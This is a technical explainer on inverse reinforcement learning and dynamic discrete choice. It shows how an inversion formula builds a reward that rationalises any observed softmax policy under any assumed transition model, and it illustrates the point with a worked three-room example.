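# Constructing a reward that explains any observed policy under any assumed transition model

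## What is observed, what is assumed and what is solved for

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal of someone's behaviour from a record of that behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a numerical goal, called the reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to use it to teach machines skills by example and to find out what reward a natural system is maximizing. Economists had by then spent more than a decade on nearly the same problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they arrived at closely related mathematics from different starting points.

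One reason to infer a reward is that rewards are hard to write down. Even putting a peg into a hole using only camera pixels takes a non-trivial reward function, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Another reason, which *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the motivation for inferring rewards, is that a reward can in principle predict what someone would do in circumstances that the record of their behaviour doesn't cover. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the tax. Past data therefore don't show what Danish car owners would do under a lower tax, but economists who had estimated what those owners want could compute it. Such predictions require the person's actual reward, not just one that reproduces the record.

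### The decision process and the three rooms

The common framework is a Markov decision process with n states and m actions. In each period the demonstrator (the person or system being observed) is in some state s, takes an action a, and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to each action in each state. A reward that arrives t periods from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

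In a small example, a person moves between three rooms arranged in a ring and numbered 0, 1 and 2. Each room has two buttons, R and L. R moves the person one room up and L one room down, except that R leads from room 2 to room 0 and L leads from room 0 to room 2. The discount factor is 0.5. An observer who watches for long enough finds that the person presses R with probability 1/4 in room 0, 6/7 in room 1 and 1/3 in room 2.

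These probabilities and the wiring of the buttons determine how often the person is in each room. In the long run, an average of 200 out of every 1,000 presses happen in room 0, 350 in room 1 and 450 in room 2. These figures are consistent because the 50 presses of L in room 1 and the 150 presses of R in room 2 lead to room 0, so its arrivals equal its 200 presses. The other two rooms balance in the same way. The last column of the table gives the log-odds of R against L, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of R divided by the probability of L.

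| Room | Presses | of R | of L | π(R\|s) | Log-odds of R against L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 50 | 150 | 1/4 | −log 3 ≈ −1.099 |
| 1 | 350 | 300 | 50 | 6/7 | log 6 ≈ 1.792 |
| 2 | 450 | 150 | 300 | 1/3 | −log 2 ≈ −0.693 |

### From strict optimality to softmax choice

In the textbook decision process, the person maximizes only expected discounted reward. This fits the table badly, because each state then nearly always has a single best action. Someone who presses R a quarter of the time in room 0 can be optimal only if both buttons have exactly the same value to them there.

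A constant reward explains any observed policy under any assumed transition model. If every action in every state earns the same reward, all policies are optimal, including the observed one, so the existence of such a reward is not evidence for anything. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the version in which the reward is zero everywhere and calls such solutions silly. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, a reward of 1 for the observed action and 0 for any other makes the observed policy the only optimal one. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions both kinds of solution and concludes that under strict optimality one can say very little about the underlying reward.

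The softmax model removes the constant solution. In it the person maximizes the expected discounted sum of

r(s,a) + λ H(π(·|s)), with H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

H is the entropy of the policy in state s. It is zero when the person is certain to take one action and reaches its maximum, log m, when all actions are equally likely. The temperature λ > 0 sets how much entropy is worth in units of reward. A policy that maximizes this sum is called soft-optimal.

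To find it, let T(s′|s,a) be the transition probabilities that the person uses in planning, and let v(s) be the most that they can expect from state s onward, entropy bonus included. The value of taking action a now and continuing optimally is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′).

In state s the person picks probabilities q(a), summing to one, that maximize Σₐ q(a) Q(s,a) − λ Σₐ q(a) log q(a). The derivative of this expression with respect to q(a) is Q(s,a) − λ log q(a) − λ. At the maximum it has the same value for every action, since otherwise shifting a little probability from one action to another would bring a gain. So q(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ). Putting this back into the expression gives the soft Bellman equation,

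v(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ),

and, because exp(v(s)/λ) is exactly the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one, the softmax policy

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ).

The soft Bellman equation is called "soft" because its right-hand side is a smoothed maximum, which lies between the largest Q(s,a) and that number plus λ log m. The smoothing disappears and the textbook model returns as λ goes to zero, while the policy approaches a uniformly random choice as λ grows. The value v appears on both sides of the equation, because Q depends on it, so it is not obvious that a solution exists. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a unique solution exists for λ = 1. Putting two different candidates for Q through the equation shrinks the largest gap between them by at least the factor γ, and repeating this drives them to a common limit. The same argument works for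 any positive λ, so a reward and a transition model determine exactly one policy.

Under this model a constant reward c makes a definite prediction, and in the three rooms the prediction is wrong. With λ = 1 the solution is v = 2(c + log 2) in every room, both buttons have the same Q, and the person presses each half the time. The table rules that out. To explain it, the values of the two buttons must differ by the right amounts, since dividing one softmax probability by another and taking logarithms gives

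λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

So R is worth about 1.792 more than L in room 1. Setting λ = 1 only fixes the unit, because doubling both the reward and the temperature doubles Q and v but leaves every probability unchanged.

### Two readings of the same equations

The derivation above explains the softmax rule by treating the entropy term as a taste for keeping one's actions unpredictable, as the literature on inverse reinforcement learning usually does. Rawat and Rust doubt that this describes people's psychology, since economic models normally assume that people care about a policy only for the rewards it brings. They point to work by Matějka and McKay in which entropy measures the cost of learning about one's options. They add that this work covers a single choice and that extending it to a sequence of choices would require a more elaborate model.

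Dynamic discrete choice assumes that a person never randomizes. In each period, every action a carries an extra payoff ε(a), a shock that the person sees and the observer does not, such as a sore finger that makes one button unpleasant to press that day. The person takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a), so the choice looks random only to the observer. The shocks are assumed to be independent across actions and periods, with mean zero and a type I extreme value (Gumbel) distribution with scale λ. At scale 1 and location μ, its distribution function is exp(−exp(−(x − μ))). The probability that all the sums Q(s,a) + ε(a) stay below x is a product of such functions, and multiplying them adds the inner exponentials. The largest sum therefore also has a Gumbel distribution, with mean log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)), which is the value of state s in the soft Bellman equation at λ = 1. The softmax formula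 gives the probability that a given action has the largest sum.

The entropy bonus, which in the first reading is a taste for randomness, corresponds here to the mean benefit from responding to the shocks. The person chooses a rarely taken action only when its shock is large, and the average shock of action a in the periods when the person chooses it is −λ log π(a|s). In room 1 this is log 7 ≈ 1.946 for L and log(7/6) ≈ 0.154 for R. Weighted by 1/7 and 6/7, these average 0.410, the entropy of the policy in room 1.

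Kang proves that when the shocks have mean zero and scale 1, and λ = 1, the two models share the same equations, policy and distribution of observed trajectories, so they cannot be distinguished from records of states and actions. Shocks with another mean only add a constant to all values. The equivalence depends on the shocks having an extreme value distribution. Rawat and Rust call that assumption restrictive but justify it because it saves computation. Normally distributed shocks, for instance, yield no closed formula.

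A third model has nearly the same form but describes different behaviour. In the Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, the person's choices follow a softmax of the ordinary Q from the textbook model without entropy or shocks. Such a person always plans as though they will act perfectly from the next period on, but continues to err. Writers use "Boltzmann-rational" for both this model and the soft-optimal one. The result that every transition model can be made to fit concerns soft-optimal behaviour, in which the person's plans allow for the randomness of their later choices.

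### Transitions in the world and transitions in the mind

The equation for Q contains T, the probabilities that the person attaches to next states when deciding what to do. The observer doesn't see T, only a record of states and actions. If the record is long, counting how often each action follows each state yields the policy, and counting how often each next state follows each state and action yields P, the transition probabilities that govern the world. Cao and colleagues give these counting estimators and show that they converge to the right values as long as every action keeps recurring in every state. Softmax choice ensures this if each state can be reached from every other. They then use the estimate of P in place of T in the person's planning problem, and write P and T with the same symbol.

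In the three rooms, the record shows that R leads up, but not whether the person knows this. Someone in room 1 who presses R six times out of seven may be trying to reach room 2. If they believe the wiring is the other way round, they may be trying to reach room 0 and failing. More observations of button presses will not settle this, because the probability of the record, given the starting room, is a product of terms π(a|s) P(s′|s,a), one for each press. T affects this product only through π. Two people with the same policy therefore leave statistically identical records, even if their beliefs and rewards differ.

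So the observer has to supply T, which is an assumption about the demonstrator's beliefs about the transitions. The usual choice is T = P, which economists call rational expectations. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes this assumption, which lets it identify the agent's expectations from observed transitions. The assumption is standard in the field according to *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025), and Rawat and Rust list it among the strong identifying assumptions.

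The phrase "rational expectations" goes back to Muth's *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961), which made a weaker assumption than dynamic choice models do. Muth hypothesized that firms' expectations tend to be distributed around the prediction of the relevant economic theory. He explicitly did not claim that firms predict perfectly or that they all expect the same thing. He also explained what would correct their expectations. If the theory forecast prices much better than firms did, an insider could profit from the difference, and the profit would vanish once the firms' aggregate expectation matched the theory. Dynamic choice models assume that a single person's beliefs are right for every state and action, but no comparable mechanism corrects a person who is mistaken about what a button does.

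Learning might instead correct people's expectations. *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* (An, Hu and Xiao, 2018) discusses Charles Manski's argument that one cohort can acquire correct expectations by watching an earlier one, and his caveat that this fails when the world changes between cohorts or when the later cohort sees only part of the earlier one's history. The paper also cites survey evidence that savers' beliefs about their own mortality differ substantially from the actuarial tables. The cited study links this discrepancy to under-saving of 30% among the young and to retirees drawing down their assets 15% more slowly. T = P seems a fair approximation for an expert pilot with thousands of hours in the same aircraft, but a much worse one for decisions about retirement, which most people go through once.

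In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) observes that the same choices may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that researchers commonly get round this by assuming a particular kind of expectations. Manski proposes asking people what they expect instead. Usually no such survey exists, so the assumption stays. If it is wrong, so that T differs from P, the demonstrator has a false belief about the transitions. The demonstrator also never revises T, however often the results of pressing the buttons conflict with it. An and colleagues likewise assume fixed beliefs when they separate subjective from objective transitions.

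The observer sees the policy π, and we assume for the argument that they know it exactly. The observer assumes the softmax form, the discount factor, the temperature and a transition model T, then solves for the reward r and obtains the value function v along with it. A pair (r, T) rationalizes π when π is soft-optimal for that pair.

The task is to find a reward that, together with a given transition model T, rationalizes the observed policy. T can be any transition model, and the policy can be any that gives every action a positive probability, as every softmax policy with finite rewards does. In the three rooms, this means finding six numbers, one for each button in each room, that reproduce the probabilities 1/4, 6/7 and 1/3. T may be the true wiring, the reversed wiring, or a belief that both buttons do nothing and the person never leaves the room. A solution always exists because one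 can invert the softmax rule to compute rewards from probabilities.

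## Building the reward from a policy and an assumed transition model

The softmax rule π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ) turns values into probabilities. Taking logarithms reverses it and gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s). Writing out Q(s,a) as r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) and solving for the reward gives the inversion formula:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′).

The observed policy supplies only the term λ log π(a|s). The analyst supplies everything else, as follows:

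1. Take the logarithm of every π(a|s) and multiply it by λ.
2. Choose any function v, that is, any n numbers, one for each state.
3. Choose any transition model T.
4. Compute r(s,a) from the formula.
5. Forget v and π, solve the decision problem forward from r and T alone, and compare the resulting policy with the observed one.

Step 5 only checks the arithmetic, because a theorem guarantees that the policies agree. Cao and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that for any policy π with positive probabilities, any discount factor below 1 and any v, exactly one reward makes π soft-optimal with v as its value function, and the formula gives that reward.

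*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits an earlier version of this result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that two rewards with the same choice probabilities, under the same transitions and discount factor, can differ only by potential shaping. Potential shaping means adding h(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) h(s′) to a reward, for some function h of the state. The inversion formula is the reward λ log π plus this shaping term, with h = v.

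### The proof, and what it requires of T

If r comes from the formula, then r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Dividing by λ, taking exponentials and summing over actions gives exp(v(s)/λ) Σₐ π(a|s), which equals exp(v(s)/λ) because the probabilities sum to 1. So v solves the soft Bellman equation, and the corresponding softmax policy is π.

For this r and T, v is the only solution to the equation, because applying the equation to any two candidates multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ. So v is the person's value function and π is the soft-optimal policy. Cao and colleagues prove uniqueness directly for this reward by showing that the difference between v and any other solution cannot be positive or negative in any state.

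The formula also yields every reward that rationalizes π under T. Because the formula is a rearrangement of the softmax rule, any such reward must satisfy it when v is that reward's own value function.

The proof uses only the facts that T's entries are nonnegative and sum to one for each state and action. The expected value of the next state is therefore a weighted average, so its difference between two candidate value functions can't exceed their largest difference at any single state. Cao and colleagues assume T = P, but their proof never uses the actual transitions P, so it applies unchanged to a person who is wrong about what every action does.

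### Three beliefs about the same buttons

The three-room example uses λ = 1, γ = 0.5 and v = (0, log 4, log 36), or about (0, 1.386, 3.584), so γv = (0, log 2, log 6). The person might hold one of three beliefs: they may know the true ring; they may think the buttons are swapped, so that R leads down and L leads up; or they may think the buttons do nothing, so that they stay where they are.

The reward for pressing R in room 0 is log(1/4) plus the value of room 0, which is 0, minus half the value of the room the person expects R to lead to. Under the true ring, R leads to room 1, and the reward is −log 4 − log 2 = −log 8. With swapped buttons, R leads to room 2, and the reward is −log 4 − log 6 = −log 24. If the buttons do nothing, the person stays in room 0, and the reward is −log 4. The table lists all the rewards, with those for v = 0 in the last column.

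| Room and button | True ring | Swapped buttons | Buttons do nothing | Any belief, with v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, R | −log 8 ≈ −2.079 | −log 24 ≈ −3.178 | −log 4 ≈ −1.386 | log(1/4) ≈ −1.386 |
| 0, L | −log 8 ≈ −2.079 | log(3/8) ≈ −0.981 | log(3/4) ≈ −0.288 | log(3/4) ≈ −0.288 |
| 1, R | log(4/7) ≈ −0.560 | log(24/7) ≈ 1.232 | log(12/7) ≈ 0.539 | log(6/7) ≈ −0.154 |
| 1, L | log(4/7) ≈ −0.560 | log(2/21) ≈ −2.351 | log(2/7) ≈ −1.253 | log(1/7) ≈ −1.946 |
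| 2, R | log 12 ≈ 2.485 | log 6 ≈ 1.792 | log 2 ≈ 0.693 | log(1/3) ≈ −1.099 |
| 2, L | log 12 ≈ 2.485 | log 24 ≈ 3.178 | log 4 ≈ 1.386 | log(2/3) ≈ −0.405 |

As an example, we check room 2 with swapped buttons. The person expects R to lead to room 1, so Q(2,R) = log 6 + log 2 = log 12. They expect L to lead to room 0, so Q(2,L) = log 24 + 0. The exponentials of these values, 12 and 24, sum to 36. The value of the room is therefore log 36, as chosen, and the person presses R with probability 12/36 = 1/3, as observed.

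That check took the values of rooms 0 and 1 from the chosen v. When the buttons do nothing, we can solve for every room's value without using v, because the soft Bellman equation for a room then contains only that room's value: V = log(exp r(s,R) + exp r(s,L)) + V/2. The exponentials sum to 1 in room 0, 2 in room 1 and 6 in room 2, and V is twice the logarithm of the sum, so the values are 0, log 4 and log 36. With swapped buttons, we have to iterate, starting from zero in every room and repeatedly applying the soft Bellman equation. The largest error in the values falls from 3.584 to 0.875, then 0.380, then 0.180, and continues towards zero.

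The person presses the buttons with the same probabilities under all three beliefs, but the preferences that explain those presses are quite different. If they believe in the true ring, they like being in room 2 and don't care which button they press, since v was chosen to make both buttons earn the same in each room. If they believe the buttons are swapped, they think R takes them from room 1 to room 0, the room with the lowest value, and they press it six times out of seven because they enjoy pressing R in room 1. If they believe the buttons do nothing, they have milder preferences for particular buttons.

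For a fixed v, changing the belief from T to T′ changes the reward by γ Σₛ′ (T(s′|s,a) − T′(s′|s,a)) v(s′). This exactly offsets the change in the discounted value the person expects from the next state, so an analyst who assumes the wrong beliefs will mistake the person's errors about what the buttons do for preferences.

A forward check can miss some mistakes. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the correct formula in its main text, but the pseudocode in its appendix reverses the signs of both v terms. With a single demonstrator this error would go unnoticed, because reversing both signs just replaces v by −v, and any v reproduces the policy. The error matters in the paper's algorithm, which solves for v by comparing two demonstrators.

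### One reward for every transition model

With v = 0, the formula reduces to r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). This reward doesn't depend on T or γ, so it rationalizes the policy under every transition model and discount factor. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) uses it as a "pseudo-reward". Rawat and Rust call it the trivial estimator, which fits behaviour perfectly but generally isn't the true reward.

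It works because it makes the future irrelevant. Suppose that the person uses some probabilities q in state s. Their expected reward plus entropy bonus for that period is

λ Σₐ q(a) log π(a|s) − λ Σₐ q(a) log q(a) = −λ Σₐ q(a) log(q(a)/π(a|s)).

The sum on the right is the relative entropy of q with respect to π(·|s), which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The person gets zero by following π and less than zero by doing anything else. No state is better than any other, so where the buttons lead doesn't affect which policy is best.

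Cao and colleagues interpret a constant v as describing a myopic person, and argue that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume one. A far-sighted person with the same policy has a different reward. Because λ log π = Q − v, the reward that the trivial estimator assigns to each action includes everything the person expects to follow from it, measured relative to the value of the state.

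Adding a constant to λ log π gives a reward that also works under every T, and when γ is positive no other reward of the form r(s,a) does. Suppose r works under every T, and let d(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ log π(a|s). Under the belief that actions never change the state, the formula gives d(s,a) = (1 − γ)v(s). This doesn't depend on the action, so we can write d(s,a) as d(s). Now take any two states x and y, and a belief under which one action leads to x from every state and another leads to y from every state. If v is now the value function for this belief, d(s) equals both v(s) − γv(x) and v(s) − γv(y). Hence v(x) = v(y), and so d(x) = d(y). Since x and y could be any two states, d is constant.

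Rewards that may also depend on the next state have more room. For any v, the reward

R(s,a,s′) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ v(s′)

rationalizes π under every T, because a person with beliefs T expects it to pay exactly what the inversion formula requires. The table already contains an example. A person in room 1 who presses R could get −0.560 for landing in room 2, 1.232 for landing in room 0 and 0.539 for staying put. These are the entries for the three beliefs, and the other rows work in the same way. So one and the same R explains the policy whether the person knows the ring, has it backwards or thinks that the buttons are dead.

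Van der Laan and colleagues show that even where λ log π is not the true reward, it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided that the analyst has the right transitions. This is because the shaping terms v(s) − γv(s′), discounted and added up along a path, cancel except for v at the starting state, which is the same for both policies. In the true ring, with room 2 as the starting state and the entropy bonus left out, always pressing L is worth −1.658 under log π and always pressing R is worth −2.092. Under the true-ring rewards in the table, the values are 1.926 and 1.492, so the difference is 0.434 in both cases. The rewards built for swapped buttons also fit the observed policy perfectly, but in the true ring they give values of 2.008 and 0.584, a difference of 1.424.

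### Counting the freedom

A reward consists of nm numbers. The policy has n(m − 1) independent probabilities, since the probabilities in each state sum to one, and each independent probability removes one degree of freedom from the reward. This leaves n degrees of freedom, which Cao and colleagues identify with the n values of v. Different choices of v give different rewards, because a reward and a transition model determine a unique value function. So for each T, the rewards that rationalize π form an n-dimensional set.

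Even knowing the true transitions doesn't remove this freedom. For a random problem with 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, Cao and colleagues fitted a reward and a value function to the exact policy, using the true transitions and six random starting points. The fitted policy differed from the true one only on the order of 10⁻⁴, but the fitted rewards were wrong. Restricting the form of the reward can help. In a problem with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic rewards, they found that only three coefficients of the value function remain free, even though the state is continuous.

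The transition model brings much more freedom. For each of the nm pairs of state and action, it has n probabilities that sum to one, so n − 1 of them are free, and T has nm(n − 1) dimensions in all. Since every T works, the pairs (r, T) that rationalize the policy form a set of

n + nm(n − 1)

dimensions. In the three rooms this is 3 + 12 = 15. There are 18 unknowns, 6 rewards and 12 transition probabilities, and the policy pins down only 3 combinations of them. For 10 states and 5 actions the total is 460, of which 450 come from T. If the discount factor is unknown as well, that adds one more dimension.

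Rawat and Rust count 1 + n(m − 1) + n²m unknowns, which is 22 in the three rooms. Their count includes the discount factor and all n transition probabilities for each state and action, although these must sum to one. It includes only n(m − 1) rewards, the number left unknown when an analyst already knows the reward of one action in each state. Even without the redundant transition probabilities, the unknowns far outnumber the n(m − 1) observed choice probabilities.

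### Actions that the person never takes

The inversion formula fails if π(a|s) = 0, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This is a limitation of the softmax model. As *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, the entropy bonus forces the optimal policy to give every action some probability, so no finite reward makes a person avoid a button altogether. To handle a zero probability, one can treat the action as unavailable in that state and sum only over the others. The proof then holds as before for every T.

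With limited data, it can be hard to tell a forbidden action from a rare one. If a person takes an action on average once in a thousand visits to a state, there is about a 37% chance that it never appears in 1,000 visits. The observed frequency is then zero, and the formula returns minus infinity instead of about −6.9 plus the terms in v. Van der Laan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all action probabilities exceed some positive bound.

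### Other ways of choosing

The construction can work for choice rules other than softmax. Suppose that a person's choice probabilities depend on Q(s,a), and that Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected continuation value W(s′), where W is some function of the Q values in the next state. The analyst can pick any Q that produces the observed probabilities, compute W from it, and set r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) W(s′). Because each state-action pair has its own reward, the reward can offset whatever the assumed transition model T contributes. The analyst must still check that solving the decision problem with this reward gives back the same Q, which it does in all the cases below.

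The construction also works for shocks that don't follow the extreme value distribution. Van der Laan and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller that choice probabilities determine the differences between the Q values in a state. If the shocks are normally distributed, the analyst must find these differences numerically, but can then proceed as before.

It also covers the person who applies a softmax to ordinary Q values and plans as if they will make no more errors. Here W(s) is the largest Q in state s. Choose any Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + u(s) and set

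r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) max_b Q(s′,b).

For any T, Q solves the ordinary Bellman equation for this reward, and its softmax is π. If W is zero everywhere, the reward becomes λ log(π(a|s)/max_b π(b|s)), which also works for every T and γ. In the three rooms, the reward is 0 for the more frequent button, and for the other button it is −log 3 in room 0, −log 6 in room 1 and −log 2 in room 2.

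For a given T, the reward can vary as much as in the soft-optimal model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this kind of policy and the optimal advantage function, which is Q minus its maximum in the state, each determine the other. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and "S′-redistribution", which moves reward between possible next states without changing its expected value. When rewards depend only on the state and action, only potential shaping applies, and it again leaves n free numbers.

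**Other penalties.** A different generalization replaces the entropy bonus. Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a person who maximizes reward minus a penalty Ω(π(·|s)), where Ω is strongly convex. The bonus λH corresponds to Ω = −λH. Writing ∇Ω for the vector of derivatives of Ω with respect to the action probabilities, they show that the reward

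t(s,a) = ∇Ω(π)(a) − Σ_b π(b|s) ∇Ω(π)(b) + Ω(π(·|s))

makes π optimal. The argument is the same as for λ log π. With this reward, using other probabilities q costs the person a Bregman divergence between q and π, a generalization of relative entropy that is zero only when they agree. T plays no part in this either, and adding v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) gives the other solutions for a particular T.

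Rolland and colleagues state a shorter version in an appendix, with ∇Ω(π) in place of λ log π, but it is not quite enough for a general penalty. Choice probabilities determine Q only up to an amount that is the same for every action in a state. If this amount varies between states, it affects where the person wants to go, and the last two terms of t(s,a) correct for it. For example, the penalty ½ Σₐ π(a|s)(π(a|s) − 1) has the derivative π(a|s) − ½ with respect to π(a|s). With v = 0, the shorter version gives this derivative as the reward, and in the true ring the person then presses R in room 0 with probability about 0.27 instead of 0.25. The formula from Jeon and colleagues subtracts a further ½ Σ_b π(b|s)² and reproduces 0.25 exactly.

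With this quadratic penalty, a person can take an action with probability zero even though all rewards are finite. Lowering the reward of such an action would not change the policy or v, so the analyst learns only an upper bound on that reward, given v and T. The analyst therefore has more freedom in choosing the reward than the n dimensions of the softmax case.

A penalty can also measure departures from a reference policy ρ. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers this as a way to include prior knowledge about the demonstrator. If the penalty is λ times the relative entropy of π with respect to ρ, then t(s,a) = λ log(π(a|s)/ρ(a|s)). If ρ is the observed policy itself, the reward is zero everywhere and habit alone explains the behaviour.

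**Finite horizons.** If the person stops after K periods, their policy may change from one period to the next. Cao and colleagues give the corresponding formula

r_t(s,a) = λ log π_t(a|s) + v_t(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v_{t+1}(s′),

in which v_K is the reward for ending in each state. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states it for v_K = 0. The proof is simpler here, because one can compute the values backwards from the last period and there is nothing to solve for simultaneously. Given v_K, the analyst can choose nK numbers freely for each T. This requires that the reward may change over time as well. If it may not, Cao and colleagues note that there may be no reward that fits.

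Under strict optimality (λ = 0), the logarithm disappears and the formula becomes r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) − G(s,a). The gap G(s,a) is zero for every action the person takes and can be any nonnegative number for the others. This again works for every T, since Q(s,a) = v(s) − G(s,a) and the actions taken have the largest Q. If the person always takes the same action in a given state, the analyst can choose n values and n(m − 1) gaps, so the set of rewards that fit has the full nm dimensions, and the observed policy constrains the reward only through inequalities. In the three-room example, the person uses both buttons in every room, so all gaps are zero. The probabilities 1/4, 6/7 and 1/3 no longer affect the reward, and choosing v = 0 makes the reward zero everywhere.

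Some choice rules cannot produce the observed policy. Under an ε-greedy rule, a person takes the best action except for a fixed small share of random choices. Rolland and colleagues point out that such a policy shows which action is best but not by how much, so their result does not extend to it. An ε-greedy person presses the worse button equally often in every room, unless two buttons are exactly tied. The person in the three rooms presses the less frequent button with probability 1/4, 1/7 and 1/3, so without ties, no reward explains these choices under an ε-greedy rule, whatever the transition model.

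## Choosing one reward among those that fit

After an analyst chooses a transition model T, the n values of v are still free, so reporting a single reward requires a rule for choosing them. Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state. Recent papers on inverse reinforcement learning also require rewards to average to zero, look for the smallest reward, or take the mean of many rewards.

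### What two fitting rewards have in common

Any two rewards that rationalize the policy under the same T differ by a potential shaping term, h(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) h(s′). Subtracting the inversion formula for one reward from the formula for the other cancels λ log π and shows that h is the difference between their value functions. Conversely, adding such a term to a reward that fits gives another reward that fits, with a value function higher by h. Rawat and Rust credit Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell with showing in 1999 that shaping leaves the policy unchanged. van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) prove the corresponding result for softmax choice in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*.

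Shaping is harmless because the added payments cancel along a path, except for h at the starting state, which no choice affects. But the cancellation requires that the T in the shaping term is the T the person plans with. If they plan with T′ instead, the added term equals

[h(s) − γ Σₛ′ T′(s′|s,a) h(s′)] + γ Σₛ′ (T′(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a)) h(s′).

The bracket is harmless under T′. The rest is a real change in the reward, and it generally changes the policy.

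In the three-room example, two of the rewards from the earlier table fit the policy under the true ring: log π, and one that is the same for both buttons in each room. Suppose the person learns that the buttons have stopped working. Either button now leaves them where they are, so only the immediate rewards matter. With log π, they still press R with probability 1/4, 6/7 and 1/3 in the three rooms, but with the other reward they press each button half the time.

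### Knowing the reward of one action

Suppose the analyst knows the reward of one action a₀, the anchor action, in every state. For that action the inversion formula becomes an equation in v alone:

v(s) = r(s,a₀) − λ log π(a₀|s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a₀) v(s′).

Let T(a₀) be the n × n matrix of the probabilities T(s′|s,a₀), and let r(a₀) and log π(a₀) be vectors with one entry per state. The solution is

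v = (I − γT(a₀))⁻¹ (r(a₀) − λ log π(a₀)).

The matrix I − γT(a₀) is always invertible. If (I − γT(a₀))x = 0, then x = γT(a₀)x. Each entry of T(a₀)x is a weighted average of the entries of x, so the largest absolute entry of x is at most γ times itself. Since γ < 1, x must be zero. So there is exactly one v, and the inversion formula gives exactly one reward for it.

The term −λ log π(a₀|s) equals v(s) − Q(s,a₀), the value the person would lose if they had to take the anchor action this period. The formula adds this loss to the known reward in each period and takes the discounted sum along the path the person would expect if they took the anchor action forever.

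In the three rooms, let L be the anchor action, with r(s,L) = 0 in every room. The values of −log π(L|s) are log(4/3) ≈ 0.288, log 7 ≈ 1.946 and log(3/2) ≈ 0.405. Under the true ring, L leads from room 0 to room 2, from there to room 1 and then back to room 0, so

v(0) = 0.288 + v(2)/2, v(2) = 0.405 + v(1)/2, v(1) = 1.946 + v(0)/2.

Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives v(0) = 0.9769 + v(0)/8, so v(0) ≈ 1.116, and the other two values follow. If the person thinks the buttons are swapped, L moves the other way round the ring, and the same calculation gives different numbers.

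| Room | v, true ring | r(s,R), true ring | v, swapped buttons | r(s,R), swapped buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.116 | −1.522 | 1.557 | −0.422 |
| 1 | 2.504 | 1.521 | 2.538 | 1.605 |
| 2 | 1.658 | 0.001 | 1.184 | −1.184 |

Both columns of rewards reproduce the observed policy exactly, and both imply that the person likes pressing R in room 1, but the rewards differ in room 2. Under the true ring, the person has almost no preference between the buttons themselves in room 2, and presses L twice as often because it leads to room 1, the most valuable room. With swapped buttons, the person expects R to lead to room 1, so they must dislike R by 1.184 to press it only a third of the time.

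### When the anchor is wrong

An analyst rarely knows the anchor action's reward and usually sets it to zero. This is a problem only if the true reward varies between states. If it is the same number k in every state, the error in v is k/(1 − γ) everywhere and every estimated reward is too low by k, which affects no choice.

In a one-off choice (γ = 0), the difference r(s,R) − r(s,L) equals λ times the log-odds, whichever action the analyst anchors. With γ > 0, the choice of anchor affects the difference, because changing the anchor adds a shaping term that usually takes different values for different actions. In the true ring, for example, the rewards for R and L in room 2 are practically equal if we set r(s,L) = 0, but R's reward is 1.086 lower than L's if we set r(s,R) = 0 instead.

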